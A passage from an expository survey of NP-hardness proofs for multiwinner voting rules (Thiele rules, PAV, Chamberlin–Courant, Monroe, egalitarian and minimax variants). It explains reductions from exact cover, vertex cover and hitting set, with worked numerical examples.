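|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c1,c2} | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| {c1,c3} | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| {c1,c4} | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| {c2,c3} | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| {c2,c4} | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| {c3,c4} | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

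Only the exact cover in Example A reaches 6. In general, a committee that is not an exact cover falls short of $3q$ by at least $1 - w_2$. With a second weight of 0.999 the shortfall can be as small as 0.001, but the threshold question still detects it. At $w_2 = 1$ the shortfall disappears, all committees of size two tie, and the proof stops working, as it should, because top-k is easy. (In a large election even PAV's 1/2 is a tiny part of the score, so this proof says little about committees that are merely close to the best.)

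Copying voters widens the score gap when a proof needs it. Zech, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change*, study how many members must be replaced when some voters change their minds. Their proof requires overlapping committees to lose at least two points, so it uses $\lceil 2/(1-w_2) \rceil$ copies of the voters who create the overlaps, or four under PAV. Four copies of every voter in Example A would give a score of 24 for the exact cover and at most 22 for any other committee.

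Giving all candidates equally many approvals does not make the reduction work for general set cover. In the opening example, $a$ has five approvals, $b$ has four and $c$ has one. Suppose we add one voter who approves only $b$ and four voters who approve only $c$, so that every pair has ten approvals. Then $\{a,b\}$ scores only 8, while the cover $\{a,c\}$ scores 10. But $\{b,c\}$ also scores 10, although neither $b$ nor $c$ contains element 5. Equal totals make the rule avoid overlaps, but sets that don't overlap can still leave elements uncovered. This cannot happen in X3C, because $q$ sets of three elements can avoid overlapping only by covering all $3q$ elements. Aziz and colleagues' proof for PAV instead starts from independent set, the problem of finding graph vertices with no edges between them.

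The number of approvals per candidate can't go below three. *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules* (Lassota and Sornat, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for every Thiele rule when each candidate has at most two approvals. If every candidate has exactly two, a committee of $k$ members has $2k$ approvals in total, so the method can replace the condition "choose $k$ candidates" with "use $2k$ approvals". In the resulting integer program, each variable appears in only two constraints, and such programs can be solved in polynomial time with methods for matching problems. Candidates with a single approval get a second one from a dummy voter whose satisfaction isn't counted.

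### Dummy candidates when the first weights are equal

The counting argument does not work for a rule with weights 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which gives a voter one point for each of the first two approved members and nothing for any more. On Example A with two seats, this rule is the same as top-k, so all pairs tie.

We can fix this by adding one more seat and a dummy candidate $d$, whom every voter approves. The dummy takes up each voter's first full point, so the other candidates are scored with the remaining weights 1, 0, 0, …, as in Chamberlin–Courant. In Example A, $\{d, c_1, c_2\}$ scores 12, because each of the six voters approves two members. The committee $\{d, c_1, c_3\}$ scores 11, because voter 1 approves all three members but contributes only 2, and voter 6 approves only the dummy. The other committees that contain $d$ score 10 or 11. A committee without $d$ receives only nine approvals,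 so it can't score more than 9. In Example B the best score is 11.

In general, suppose the weights first fall after position $p$, so that $w_1 = \dots = w_p > w_{p+1}$. We add $p-1$ dummies and $p-1$ seats. After the dummies, a voter's next approved member is worth $w_p$ and the one after that is worth less, so the counting argument applies again.

We still have to show that the dummies are elected. Any committee that lacks a dummy must contain an ordinary candidate, and we can give that candidate's seat to the missing dummy. No voter is worse off, because everyone who approved the ordinary candidate also approves the dummy. So some best committee contains all the dummies, which is enough to answer the threshold question. Lassota and Sornat prove a general version of this. One candidate dominates another if its supporters include all of the other's supporters and at least one more voter.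 Under any Thiele rule, some winning committee has no member who is dominated by a candidate outside it. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* contains a stricter argument for elections in which each ordinary candidate has three approvals. Leaving out a dummy loses one approval from every voter, and the ordinary candidate who replaces it adds only three. With more than three voters, every committee that reaches the threshold must therefore contain all the dummies.

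Skowron and colleagues use dummies in the same way but start from vertex cover on graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges. Vertex cover remains NP-hard on these graphs, and *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) notes that this is true even if the graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. There is a voter for each of the $n$ edges, who approves the edge's two endpoints and all $p-1$ dummies. The committee has $K + p - 1$ seats, and the threshold is

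$$n\,(w_1 + \dots + w_p) + (3K - n)\,w_{p+1}.$$

The threshold is the score that the $K$ vertices reach if they form a vertex cover. Of their $3K$ approvals, each of the $n$ voters then gets at least one, worth $w_p$, and the remaining $3K - n$ are second approvals, worth $w_{p+1}$ each. If an edge is uncovered, its voter lacks an approval worth $w_p$, and another voter gets that approval as a second one, worth only $w_{p+1}$. Each uncovered edge thus lowers the score by $w_p - w_{p+1}$. For example, take PAV, which needs no dummies because $p = 1$, and the graph with four vertices and all six edges between them. Any two vertices leave one edge uncovered and score 5.5, which is below the threshold of 6.

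This version allows overlaps, because two chosen vertices may share an edge. Ballots are also short, since each voter approves only $p + 1$ candidates. However, each dummy has $n$ approvals, so for rules with $p \ge 2$ the proof doesn't show hardness for elections in which every candidate has three approvals.

Zech and colleagues complete their proof with the same step. They first prove hardness for unit-decreasing rules, then extend the result to every Thiele rule except top-k by adding dummy candidates whom every voter approves.

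Dummies can also help with rules whose weights rise. For example, a rule with weights $0, 1, 0, 0, \ldots$ counts only each voter's second-best committee member. With approval ballots, the score is the number of voters who approve at least two members. If the committee includes a dummy whom everyone approves, the score becomes the number of voters who approve at least one of the other members. On Example A, $\{d, c_1, c_2\}$ scores 6 and every other committee scores at most 5. Skowron and colleagues use this method to show that the rule that counts only the $j$-th best member is NP-hard for every fixed $j$.

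### Opposite ballots when only the last weight falls

Some rules have weights that depend on the committee size. Skowron and colleagues give the example of an airline that doesn't know how many films a passenger will watch. If every number from 0 to $k$ is equally likely, the passenger watches the $i$-th best of the $k$ films with probability $(k-i+1)/(k+1)$, so the weights are proportional to $k, k-1, \dots, 1$. The second weight is already smaller than the first, so the counting argument applies. The hard case for the method is the rule with $k-1$ weights of 1 followed by a 0, which counts every committee member except the voter's least liked one.

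Dummies don't help here. The weights fall after position $p = k-1$, so the construction needs $k-2$ dummies. That leaves only two seats for real candidates, and trying every pair solves a covering problem with two choices.

With approval ballots, this rule differs from top-k only in that voters who approve the entire committee lose a point. If every ballot has fewer than $k$ names, no voter can do that, and the rule is as easy as top-k. A hardness proof must therefore include ballots with at least $k$ names. Skowron and colleagues do this by creating two voters for each edge of a graph, one who approves only the edge's two endpoints and one who approves all the remaining vertices.

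Each committee member is approved by exactly one voter in the pair, so the pair always has $k$ approvals in total. Only a voter who approves all $k$ members loses a point. With $k \ge 3$, the voter who approves just the endpoints never loses one, and the other voter loses one exactly when neither endpoint is on the committee. The pair's score is therefore $k$ if the committee covers the edge and $k-1$ if it doesn't. With $n$ edges, a committee scores $kn$ if and only if it is a vertex cover.

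For example, a cycle with vertices 1 to 5 has five edges, which give ten voters. With $k = 3$, the vertex cover $\{1,3,4\}$ scores 15. The committee $\{1,2,3\}$ scores 14 because it doesn't cover the edge between 4 and 5. The voter who approves just 4 and 5 contributes nothing, and the opposite voter contributes only 2 despite approving all three members. Of the ten possible committees, the five vertex covers score 15, and the other five, which each consist of three consecutive vertices, score 14.

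With opposite ballots, the reduction also doesn't need to start from a regular graph. In any graph, exactly one voter in each pair approves a given vertex, so every vertex has $n$ approvals. All committees therefore tie under top-k, and they differ only in the points lost from voters who approve every committee member.

### The general theorem

The main hardness theorem of Skowron and colleagues allows the weights to change in any way from one committee size to the next, as long as they never rise and are not all equal. This complicates the dummy construction. The number of dummies we need depends on where the weights drop, but adding dummies makes the committee larger, and the weights may drop somewhere else in a larger committee.

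We solve this by fixing the committee size first. For a vertex cover instance with a target of $K$ vertices, the election has $2K$ seats, and we look up the weights for that size. Vertices get $K$ of the seats. The other $K$ go to dummies, which every edge voter approves, and fillers, which no edge voter approves.

If the weights fall after some position $p \le K$, the construction uses the short edge ballots, with $p-1$ dummies and $K-p+1$ fillers. (The paper prints $2K-p+1$ fillers, which would make the committee too large.) To make sure that the fillers win, each has its own group of $2n$ extra voters, who approve it and the dummies.

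If the first $K+1$ weights are all equal, the weights fall after some position $p > K$, and the construction uses opposite ballots. Every edge voter also approves $p+1-K$ dummies. A voter who approves all $K$ vertices on the committee then approves $p+1$ members, the last of which gets less than full weight, while every other edge voter approves at most $p$. The remaining $2K-p-1$ seats go to fillers, whom $2n+1$ extra voters approve. Each filler adds $2n+1$ points, more than any other candidate can.

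With $K = 3$, and so six seats, the construction looks like this for five different rules.

| Weights for six seats | Dummies | Fillers | Seats for vertices | Ballots of edge voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Endpoints |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Endpoints |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Endpoints |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Opposite pairs |
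| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Opposite pairs |

A Thiele rule in the usual sense has one infinite sequence of weights for all committee sizes, so the position $p$ at which the weights fall is a constant. The proof then needs only dummies, without fillers or opposite ballots. Lackner and Skowron state the theorem in this form, for unrestricted ballots. But every Thiele rule can be computed in polynomial time when the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive. Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, and Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations*, found this independently.

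### Artificial exceptions

The theorem requires the weights to be unequal at every committee size. Skowron and colleagues explain in a footnote that, if P ≠ NP, unequal weights at infinitely many sizes do not guarantee that a rule is NP-hard. Their argument follows Richard Ladner's theorem that, if P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

The counterexample is a family of weights that alternates between two rules. The weights are all 1 (top-k) for a long stretch of committee sizes, then 1, 0, 0, … (Chamberlin–Courant) for the next. Roughly, the Chamberlin–Courant stretches are long enough that every polynomial-time algorithm makes a mistake in one of them, so the problem is not in P. The top-k stretches are long enough to rule out every reduction. A reduction runs in polynomial time, which limits the size of the elections it can produce. For some range of inputs, all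 the larger elections it can produce fall into a top-k stretch, where they are easy to solve. If such a reduction were correct, the hard problem would be easy too.

Nobody would use such a rule to elect a committee, but the example explains why the word "natural" appears in the conjecture that top-k is the only natural easy case. Unlike the main theorem, the conjecture also covers increasing weights.

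### Opposite ballots without a fixed committee size

Opposite ballots also work when the committee has no fixed size. Under net-approval voting, which Brams and Kilgour also suggested, a voter gives a committee one point for each member they approve and takes away one point for each member they don't. The committee with the highest total wins. This rule is easy to compute, since a candidate raises the total exactly when more than half of the voters approve them.

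Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon (2018), in *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners*, consider a more general rule in which a voter who approves $x$ committee members and disapproves $y$ contributes $f(x) - g(y)$, where $f$ and $g$ start at 0 and never decrease. If $f(x) = x$ and $g(y) = 2y$, a candidate needs the approval of two thirds of the voters, and the rule is still easy to compute. They prove that the rule is NP-hard for another choice of functions, where $f$ is 4 for one or more approved members, and $g$ is 1 for one disapproved member and 2 for two or more.

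The proof starts from restricted X3C, with $n$ elements and $n$ sets. Each element gets two set voters, who approve the sets that contain it, and one antiset voter, who approves all the other sets. If the committee has at least five members, the three voters contribute the following.

| Chosen sets that contain the element | Each set voter | Antiset voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 |
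| One | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 7 |
| Two or three | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 |

The threshold is $7n$, so a committee of this size can reach it only if every element lies in exactly one chosen set. The set voters alone would not guarantee this, because electing all the candidates would satisfy them. Each is happiest once some approved candidate is on the committee, and the penalty for other members stops growing at 2. In the earlier proofs, the fixed number of seats ruled out electing everyone. Here the antiset voter rules it out by losing a point when a second chosen set contains the element.

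The table is wrong for smaller committees, where voters disapprove of too few members to get the full penalty. In the restricted version of Example A, with the extra sets $\{1,3,6\}$ and $\{2,3,5\}$, the committee $\{c_1, c_3\}$ covers element 1 twice and element 6 not at all. The voters for element 1 contribute 6 in total, those for element 6 contribute 0, and those for each of the other four elements contribute 9. The total is 42, exactly $7n$ for $n = 6$, even though the two sets are not a cover.

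Large instances don't have this problem. A committee with at most five members covers at most 15 elements. The voters for a covered element contribute at most 12 points, and those for an uncovered one at most 2. The total is at most $150 + 2n$, which is below $7n$ once $n$ is greater than 30. Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon assume $n > 39$, which loses no generality because one can solve the smaller instances by trying every selection of sets.

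## Adapting the proof to ranked ballots

With Borda utilities, a voter who ranks $m$ candidates assigns them the values $m-1, m-2, \dots, 0$, each exactly once. The approval proofs don't carry over directly, because they need voters who value some candidates at 1 and the rest at 0. In Example A, voter 3 approves only $c_1$. Ranking $c_1$ first among the four candidates makes it worth 3, but also makes another candidate worth 2. A committee can therefore leave this voter uncovered and lose only one point, which it may win back from voters who get a higher-ranked representative. Lu and Boutilier point out in a footnote to their 2010 workshop paper, *Budgeted Social Choice*, that the 2008 hardness result for Chamberlin–Courant therefore doesn't settle the Borda version.

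With ranked ballots, the order of the approved candidates also matters. Suppose each voter in Example A ranks the approved candidates first, with $c_3$ and $c_4$ ahead of $c_1$ and $c_2$, and then the rest in numerical order. The exact cover $\{c_1, c_2\}$ scores 12, while $\{c_3, c_4\}$ scores 16 despite leaving element 3 uncovered, so Chamberlin–Courant would elect a committee that is not an exact cover.

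### Private blocks of dummies

Lu and Boutilier solve this by making any uncovered voter greatly worsen a committee's score. They reduce from hitting set, where the committee must contain someone from every ballot. Let $B_1, \dots, B_n$ be the ballots and $L$ the sum of their sizes. Each ballot becomes a voter, who ranks the candidates as follows.

- The members of $B_i$ come first, in any order.
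- Next come $L$ dummy candidates that belong to voter $i$ alone.
- The remaining real candidates follow, and after them the other voters' dummies.

Lu and Boutilier allow any order in the last part, but putting the real candidates ahead of the other voters' dummies simplifies the proof. The committee size $k$ stays the same, and the threshold is $nm - L$.

The ballots in Example A have 2, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 names, so $L = 12$. With 12 dummies for each of the six voters, there are $4 + 72 = 76$ candidates, and the threshold is $6 \times 76 - 12 = 444$. If approved candidates appear in numerical order, $\{c_1, c_2\}$ contains every voter's first choice and scores $6 \times 75 = 450$. In Example B, the same committee contains no candidate approved by voter 6, who approves only $c_4$. Voter 6 ranks $c_1$ higher than $c_2$, in position 14, which is worth 62 points, so the committee scores $5 \times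 75 + 62 = 437$.

Here are the scores of $\{c_1, c_2\}$ for different numbers of dummies per voter.

| Dummies per voter | Candidates | Threshold | Score in Example A | Score in Example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 17 |
| 5 | 34 | 192 | 198 | 192 |
| 6 | 40 | 228 | 234 | 227 |
| 12 | 76 | 444 | 450 | 437 |

Without dummies, all six committees in Example B reach 12, so the instance passes although it has no cover. Five dummies per voter are too few to fix this, but six are enough. Lu and Boutilier's choice of $L$ is larger than this instance needs, but it works for every instance.

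A threshold of 18 would separate the two examples in the first row, but only because the numerical order puts $c_1$ and $c_2$ on top. In the less favorable order above, with 12 dummies per voter, $\{c_1,c_2\}$ scores 444, while $\{c_3,c_4\}$ scores at most 437. The proof's threshold allows for the worst case, in which every voter's representative is the last candidate in $B_i$.

### Both directions, and the repair step

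A voter whose best committee member is in position $p$ contributes $m - p$ to the committee's score. A committee therefore scores at least $nm - L$ exactly when the positions of the voters' best committee members add up to at most $L$.

Suppose $k$ candidates hit every ballot. Each voter then has a representative in one of the top $|B_i|$ positions, so the representatives' positions add up to at most $L$.

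For the other direction, suppose a committee of real candidates reaches the threshold but misses some ballot $B_i$. Voter $i$'s best member comes after the private block, in position $|B_i| + L + 1$ or later. That position alone is larger than $L$, which contradicts the assumption, so the committee hits every ballot.

This leaves committees that contain dummies, which can reach the threshold without hitting every ballot. In Example B with three seats, the committee of $c_1$, $c_2$ and the first dummy of voter 6 scores $5 \times 75 + 74 = 449$, above the threshold of 444, but neither $c_1$ nor $c_2$ is on voter 6's ballot. The answer is still right because the instance has a solution with three candidates, but a proof has to show that such a solution exists whenever a committee with dummies reaches the threshold.

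Lu and Boutilier note in their proof sketch that we can replace the dummy with a candidate from the voter's own ballot. To see why this does no harm, first assume that no ballot is empty, since an empty ballot immediately makes the answer no. Now take a dummy from voter $i$'s block. There are two cases.

If the committee has no member from $B_i$, we replace the dummy with any candidate in $B_i$. Voter $i$ ranks this candidate above the entire block and so gains. The other voters rank every real candidate above voter $i$'s dummies, so none of them loses. In the example, replacing the dummy with $c_4$ raises the score from 449 to 450.

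If the committee already has a member from $B_i$, the dummy represents nobody. Voter $i$ prefers that member to the dummy, and so does everyone else, because the member is a real candidate. We can therefore give the dummy's seat to any real candidate not yet on the committee.

Repeating this removes all the dummies without lowering the score. So if any committee reaches the threshold, some committee of only real candidates does too, and it hits every ballot.

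The repair works only because the blocks are private, so each dummy can stand in for a missing candidate with only one voter. If all voters in Example B shared the same 12 dummies, there would be 16 candidates and a threshold of 84. The committee of $c_1$ and the first dummy would then score 84, since three voters rank $c_1$ first and the other three rank the dummy right after their approved candidates. The unsolvable instance would therefore pass.

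### The price of a gap

A reduction must run in polynomial time, which limits how large a gap it can create under Borda utilities. If utilities can be any numbers, a gap of a billion takes only ten digits to write down, but in a ranking it needs a billion candidates in between. Lu and Boutilier need a gap of only $L$, which is at most the number of voters times the number $s$ of real candidates. Their election has $s + nL$ candidates. For a restricted X3C instance with 30 elements and 30 sets, $L$ is 90, so each of the 30 voters ranks 2,730 candidates. A computer can write down all 81,900 ballot entries immediately.

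The threshold also has to leave some room below the maximum score. As we saw, checking whether everyone can have their first choice is easy, and Betzler and colleagues extend this to any fixed allowance $R$. If the total may fall short of the maximum by at most $R$ points, at most $R$ voters get less than their first choice. One can try every group of up to $R$ voters and every way of distributing the shortfall among them. A ranking has exactly one candidate in each position, so each attempt determines who must be on the committee. In Lu and Boutilier's elections the allowance is $L - n$, which is 6 in Example A but grows with the instance.

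The gaps are small compared with the total score. In Example B, the committee misses the threshold by 7 points out of 444. This fits the fact that polynomial-time methods can get as close as one likes to the best Chamberlin–Courant score under Borda utilities.

### Monroe's rule with rankings

Betzler and colleagues prove the same result for Monroe's rule. Hitting set, like set cover, can give committee members unequal numbers of voters, so the proof adds $n(k-1)$ extra voters who rank all the real candidates first. With $nk$ voters in total, each member must represent exactly $n$. Even if one member represents all the original voters, the extra voters can fill the other members' shares with little misrepresentation.

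Each voter, including the extra ones, gets a private block of $nsk$ dummies, where $s$ is again the number of real candidates. A voter's misrepresentation is the number of candidates the voter ranks above his or her representative, and the total over all voters may be at most $nsk$. In Example A there are 12 voters, each with a block of 48 dummies, so there are 580 candidates. The committee $\{c_1, c_2\}$ gives the six original voters their first choices as representatives. Three of the extra voters are assigned to $c_1$, their first choice, and the other three to $c_2$, their second choice, so the total misrepresentation is 3. In Example B, with the committee $\{c_1, c_2\}$, voter 6 ranks $c_4$ and 48 dummies above his or her representative, so this voter's misrepresentation alone is at least 49, which exceeds the limit of 48.

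No repair step is necessary, because a committee that meets the bound can't include a dummy. The dummy would have to represent $n$ voters, only one of whom ranks it inside his or her own block, and any one of the others would be enough to exceed the bound. Chamberlin–Courant doesn't require a member to represent $n$ voters, so for that rule Betzler and colleagues replace the dummy as Lu and Boutilier do.

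### Counting more than one member

Skowron and colleagues extend the result to rules that count each voter's best $j$ committee members equally, for any fixed $j$. They add $j-1$ seats and put the same $j-1$ new candidates at the top of every ballot. A candidate's Borda utility is the number of candidates ranked below, so these additions don't change the other candidates' utilities. For $j = 2$ in Example A, the added candidate $d$ has utility 76 for every voter. The committee $\{d, c_1, c_2\}$ scores $456 + 450 = 906$, against a threshold of $456 + 444 = 900$. In Example B it scores 893. Since every voter ranks $d$ first, replacing another member with $d$ never lowers the score.

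The same addition works for the rule that counts only the $j$-th best member, as it did in the approval version. *Parameterized Algorithms for Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) shows that the rule for $j = 2$ is in one respect harder with rankings than with approval ballots. With approval ballots, the rule has a method that is fast when there are few voters, however many candidates there are. With Borda utilities, such a method for this rule would contradict a standard assumption in complexity theory, although Chamberlin–Courant has one. The proof reduces from the problem of finding a fully connected group of differently colored vertices in a graph, and it again fills the ballots with new dummies for each voter.

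### Ignoring only the worst member

The previous section used opposite ballots to prove hardness for the approval rule that counts every committee member except the voter's least liked one. Skowron and colleagues prove that this rule is also hard to compute with Borda utilities, but their proof takes several pages of an appendix instead of a few lines.

The reduction for ranked ballots uses the same idea and starts from vertex cover with a target of $K$ vertices. Each edge has two voters. One ranks the edge's endpoints high and the other vertices low, and the other voter does the opposite. Every ballot has a long block $H$ of fillers between the high and low groups, and two further candidates, $d_1$ and $d_2$, at the top. The committee has $K + 2$ seats. If it contains $d_1$, $d_2$ and $K$ vertices, the numbers of members that an edge's two voters rank above the fillers add up to $K + 4$.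 If the committee covers the edge, each voter has a member below the fillers, so ignoring the worst member loses almost no utility. If it doesn't, one voter ranks all $K + 2$ members above the fillers, and ignoring the worst one loses a lot of utility.

The fillers cause the difficulty. Both voters in a pair value a filler at roughly the length of the block, while only one of them values a vertex that much, so the edge voters would prefer a committee of fillers. Private blocks would not help in the same way, because this rule counts nearly all the members and a voter's own dummies could replace the vertices.

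Skowron and colleagues instead outvote the edge voters by adding many pairs of voters who all rank the fillers last. One voter in each pair ranks $d_1$ first, then the vertices in order, then $d_2$. The other ranks $d_2$ first, then the vertices in reverse order, then $d_1$. If a committee contains both $d_1$ and $d_2$ and no fillers, the first voter ignores $d_2$ and the second ignores $d_1$, so neither ignores a vertex. Because the vertex orders are reversed, each pair gives every vertex the same total. The pairs therefore keep the fillers out and leave the choice of vertices to the edge voters.

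For the cycle with five vertices and $K = 3$, the construction with approval ballots needed ten voters and five candidates. With ranked ballots, it needs about 9.7 million voters and 987 candidates, 980 of them fillers. The edge voters contribute 34,469 points to the vertex cover $\{1,3,4\}$, which is above their threshold of 34,300, but only 33,490 to $\{1,2,3\}$, which misses an edge. The size of the election is still polynomial in the size of the graph, as the proof requires.

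### What stayed open

Skowron and colleagues left the Borda case open for other weights and described the extension as "technical (but conceptually easy)". Their overview has question marks for three families of weights. The weights $k, k-1, \dots, 1$ suit an airline that doesn't know how many films a passenger will watch. Weights that shrink by a constant factor suit a library where any journal may be out on loan. Hurwicz weights count only a voter's best and worst committee members.

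Later papers treat the NP-hardness of harmonic Borda, which applies PAV's weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … to Borda utilities, as settled. *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* (Faliszewski, Skowron, Slinko and colleagues, 2017) states that the rule and its variants with weights $1, 1/2^p, 1/3^p, \dots$ are NP-hard for every $p > 0$, and that this follows immediately from the work of Skowron and colleagues. However, the Borda theorems in that work cover only the weights discussed above. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) also reports that harmonic Borda is NP-hard, citing earlier work.

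A short direct proof covers every rule with nonincreasing weights and $w_1 = 1 > w_2$. Take an X3C instance with $3q$ elements and $s$ sets, and let each voter rank their approved candidates first, then a private block of $x$ dummies, then the other real candidates, then the other voters' dummies. A real candidate is then worth $m - x$ to a voter, plus $x$ if the voter approves the candidate, minus an error of at most $s$. Summed over all voters, the score of a committee of real candidates is a fixed amount plus $x$ times its score under approval ballots, minus an error of at most $3q \cdot s \cdot (w_1 + \dots + w_q)$.

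The counting argument from the previous section completes the proof. With approval ballots, an exact cover scores $3q$ and any other committee scores at least $1 - w_2$ less. A dummy counts as at most an approved candidate for one voter and at most an unapproved one for all the others, so it adds at most one approval, while a real candidate adds three. Committees with dummies therefore score even lower. If $x$ is large enough that $x(1-w_2)$ exceeds the error, only exact covers reach the threshold.

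For harmonic Borda with two seats, 100 dummies per voter are enough in our examples. There are then 604 candidates, an exact cover scores at least 5,100, and any other committee scores at most 5,086. The committee $\{c_1, c_2\}$ scores 5,121 in Example A and 5,070 in Example B.

This also settles two of the three cases marked with a question mark. If each weight is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, $1 - w_2$ is a constant. If the weights are $k, k-1, \dots, 1$, then $1 - w_2$ is $1/k$ after scaling, so the blocks only need to be $k$ times longer. The counting argument does not cover Hurwicz weights, because they rise at the end.

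Another family of rules between top-k and Chamberlin–Courant takes the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of a voter's Borda utilities for the committee members. With $p = 1$ this is top-k, and as $p$ grows it approaches Chamberlin–Courant. Faliszewski, Skowron, Slinko and Talmon (2017) prove that the rule is NP-hard for every rational $p > 1$. Their proof follows Lu and Boutilier's idea but needs much more padding, because every committee member now adds something to every voter's score.

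All these proofs need voters who agree on almost nothing below their top few candidates. If the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that they all fit one left-to-right order of the candidates, *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (2016) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every rule with non-increasing weights.

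## Adapting the proof to fairness objectives and item costs

All the rules so far add up the voters' satisfaction, so a committee can win while leaving some voters with nothing. The simplest way to prevent this is to judge a committee by its worst-off voter:

$$\min_{i \in N} \sum_{c \in W} u_i(c).$$

With approval ballots, this score is at least 1 exactly when the chosen sets form a cover, as for the worst-off version of Chamberlin–Courant. The plain translation from set cover therefore proves the rule NP-hard, with $k = K$ and a threshold of 1. It doesn't need the regularity of X3C. Under PAV overlapping sets could outscore a cover, but here a voter who approves several members can't make up for one who approves none. In Example A, $\{c_1, c_2\}$ scores 1 and the other five committees score 0. In Example B all six score 0. (Because the scores are 0 and 1, a fast method that guaranteed any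 fixed fraction of the best score would also solve set cover.)

Each voter's utility is still a plain sum, as under top-k, which gives all six committees the same score. Top-k is easy to compute because we can swap the order of its two sums, but we can't swap a minimum with a sum. In Example A, $c_1$ and $c_2$ each score 0 alone because each leaves three voters with nothing, but together they score 1.

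### Five rules for ranked ballots

Aziz, Faliszewski and colleagues (2018), in *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules*, compare five rules for ranked ballots with their worst-off versions.

| Rule | What a voter counts | Sum over voters | Worst-off voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | 1 point if the first choice wins a seat | Easy | Easy |
| Bloc | Members among the voter's top k | Easy | NP-hard |
| k-Borda | Borda utilities of all members | Easy | NP-hard |
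| Chamberlin–Courant | Borda utility of the best member | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Pessimist | Borda utility of the worst member | NP-hard | Easy |

The trick that makes top-k easy also works for the last row. The score is the lowest utility that any voter has for any member, and we can swap the order of the two minimums just as we can swap two sums. We assign each candidate the lowest utility that any voter has for them and elect the $k$ candidates with the highest values. SNTV is easy because its worst-off score is 1 only if at most $k$ different candidates are ranked first.

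The two objectives can lead to different committees even when the totals are close. In an election with eight voters, seven candidates and two seats, k-Borda elects a committee with a total of 63, but one voter gets only 2 points from it. The version that maximizes the worst-off voter's score elects a committee with a total of 61 that gives every voter at least 6.

Aziz, Faliszewski and colleagues reduce from set cover for Bloc. The proof is especially short if we start from restricted X3C, where each voter (element) approves three candidates (sets), and assume $k = q \ge 3$. Each voter ranks these three first, then $k-3$ private dummies, then everyone else. Each real candidate is in the top $k$ of three voters, while each dummy is in the top $k$ of only one. So a committee of size $k$ can include a top-$k$ candidate for each of the $3k$ voters only if all its members are real candidates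 whose sets don't overlap.

Their proof for k-Borda shows how the worst-off objective changes which proof techniques work. Several earlier proofs added many copies of voters to outvote the others. Copies don't change a minimum, but a single voter can now veto a candidate. The proof fills the rankings with three huge groups of dummy candidates and needs only three voters to keep them all off the committee. Two of these voters rank two of the groups last, in opposite orders, and the third ranks the remaining group last. When the rule added up the voters' scores and ignored each voter's worst committee member, keeping the dummies out took millions of voters for a graph with five vertices.

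The reduction starts from the problem of finding a fully connected group of differently colored vertices, and the numbers of voters and seats depend only on the size of that group. The worst-off version of k-Borda therefore probably has no algorithm that is fast whenever there are few voters, although Chamberlin–Courant does.

### Between the sum and the minimum

Elkind and Ismaili (2015), in *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule*, study rules between the two objectives. Each rule sorts the voters' Chamberlin–Courant utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the first weight on the lowest utility. Equal weights give the usual rule, and the weights 1, 0, 0, … count only the worst-off voter. Other weights ignore the $d$ least satisfied voters, or count only those.

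In one example, six voters rank six candidates and elect two. The committee with the highest total utility, 27, leaves one voter with a utility of 2. Another committee has a total of 26 but gives every voter at least 3, the highest minimum possible.

Finding the winner is NP-hard if the weights are part of the input, because they can then all be equal. This alone doesn't show that the rule is hard for any particular weights between the two extremes.

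For Chamberlin–Courant, maximizing the utility of the worst-off voter is no harder than maximizing total utility, because a program for the second problem can solve the first. To test whether some committee gives every voter at least $z$, we add $\Delta$, equal to $n$ times the largest utility, to every utility of at least $z$ and set all other utilities to 0. (The paper prints the committee size in place of $n$ in the definition of $\Delta$.) The best total is then at least $n\Delta$ exactly when such a committee exists. We run this test with each different utility as $z$, which takes at most $n \times m$ tests.

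This works because under Chamberlin–Courant a voter reaches $z$ through a single candidate. With additive utilities, two candidates who each give a voter less than $z$ can together bring the voter to $z$, so changing the utilities one at a time no longer determines whether the voter reaches it. The method cannot work there unless P = NP, because maximizing the minimum utility is hard while maximizing the sum is easy.

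Elkind and Ismaili give a polynomial-time method for single-peaked rankings when the weights take only a few distinct values and the utilities are not too large. They leave open the rule that compares committees by their worst-off voter, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on, because that rule needs a different weight for every voter.

### Minimax approval voting

*A Minimax Procedure for Electing Committees* (Brams, Kilgour and Sanver, 2006) proposes a rule that measures disagreement instead of utility. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates who are approved but not elected, or elected but not approved. The rule elects the committee whose largest distance to any ballot is smallest. The paper's version also weights ballots by how close they are to other ballots, but the complexity results below are for the unweighted rule.

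If voter $i$ approves the set $A_i$, the distance is

$$k + |A_i| - 2\,|A_i \cap W|.$$

The first two terms don't depend on who is elected, so minimizing the sum of the distances means maximizing the total number of approvals, which top-k does. Minimizing the largest distance is NP-hard.

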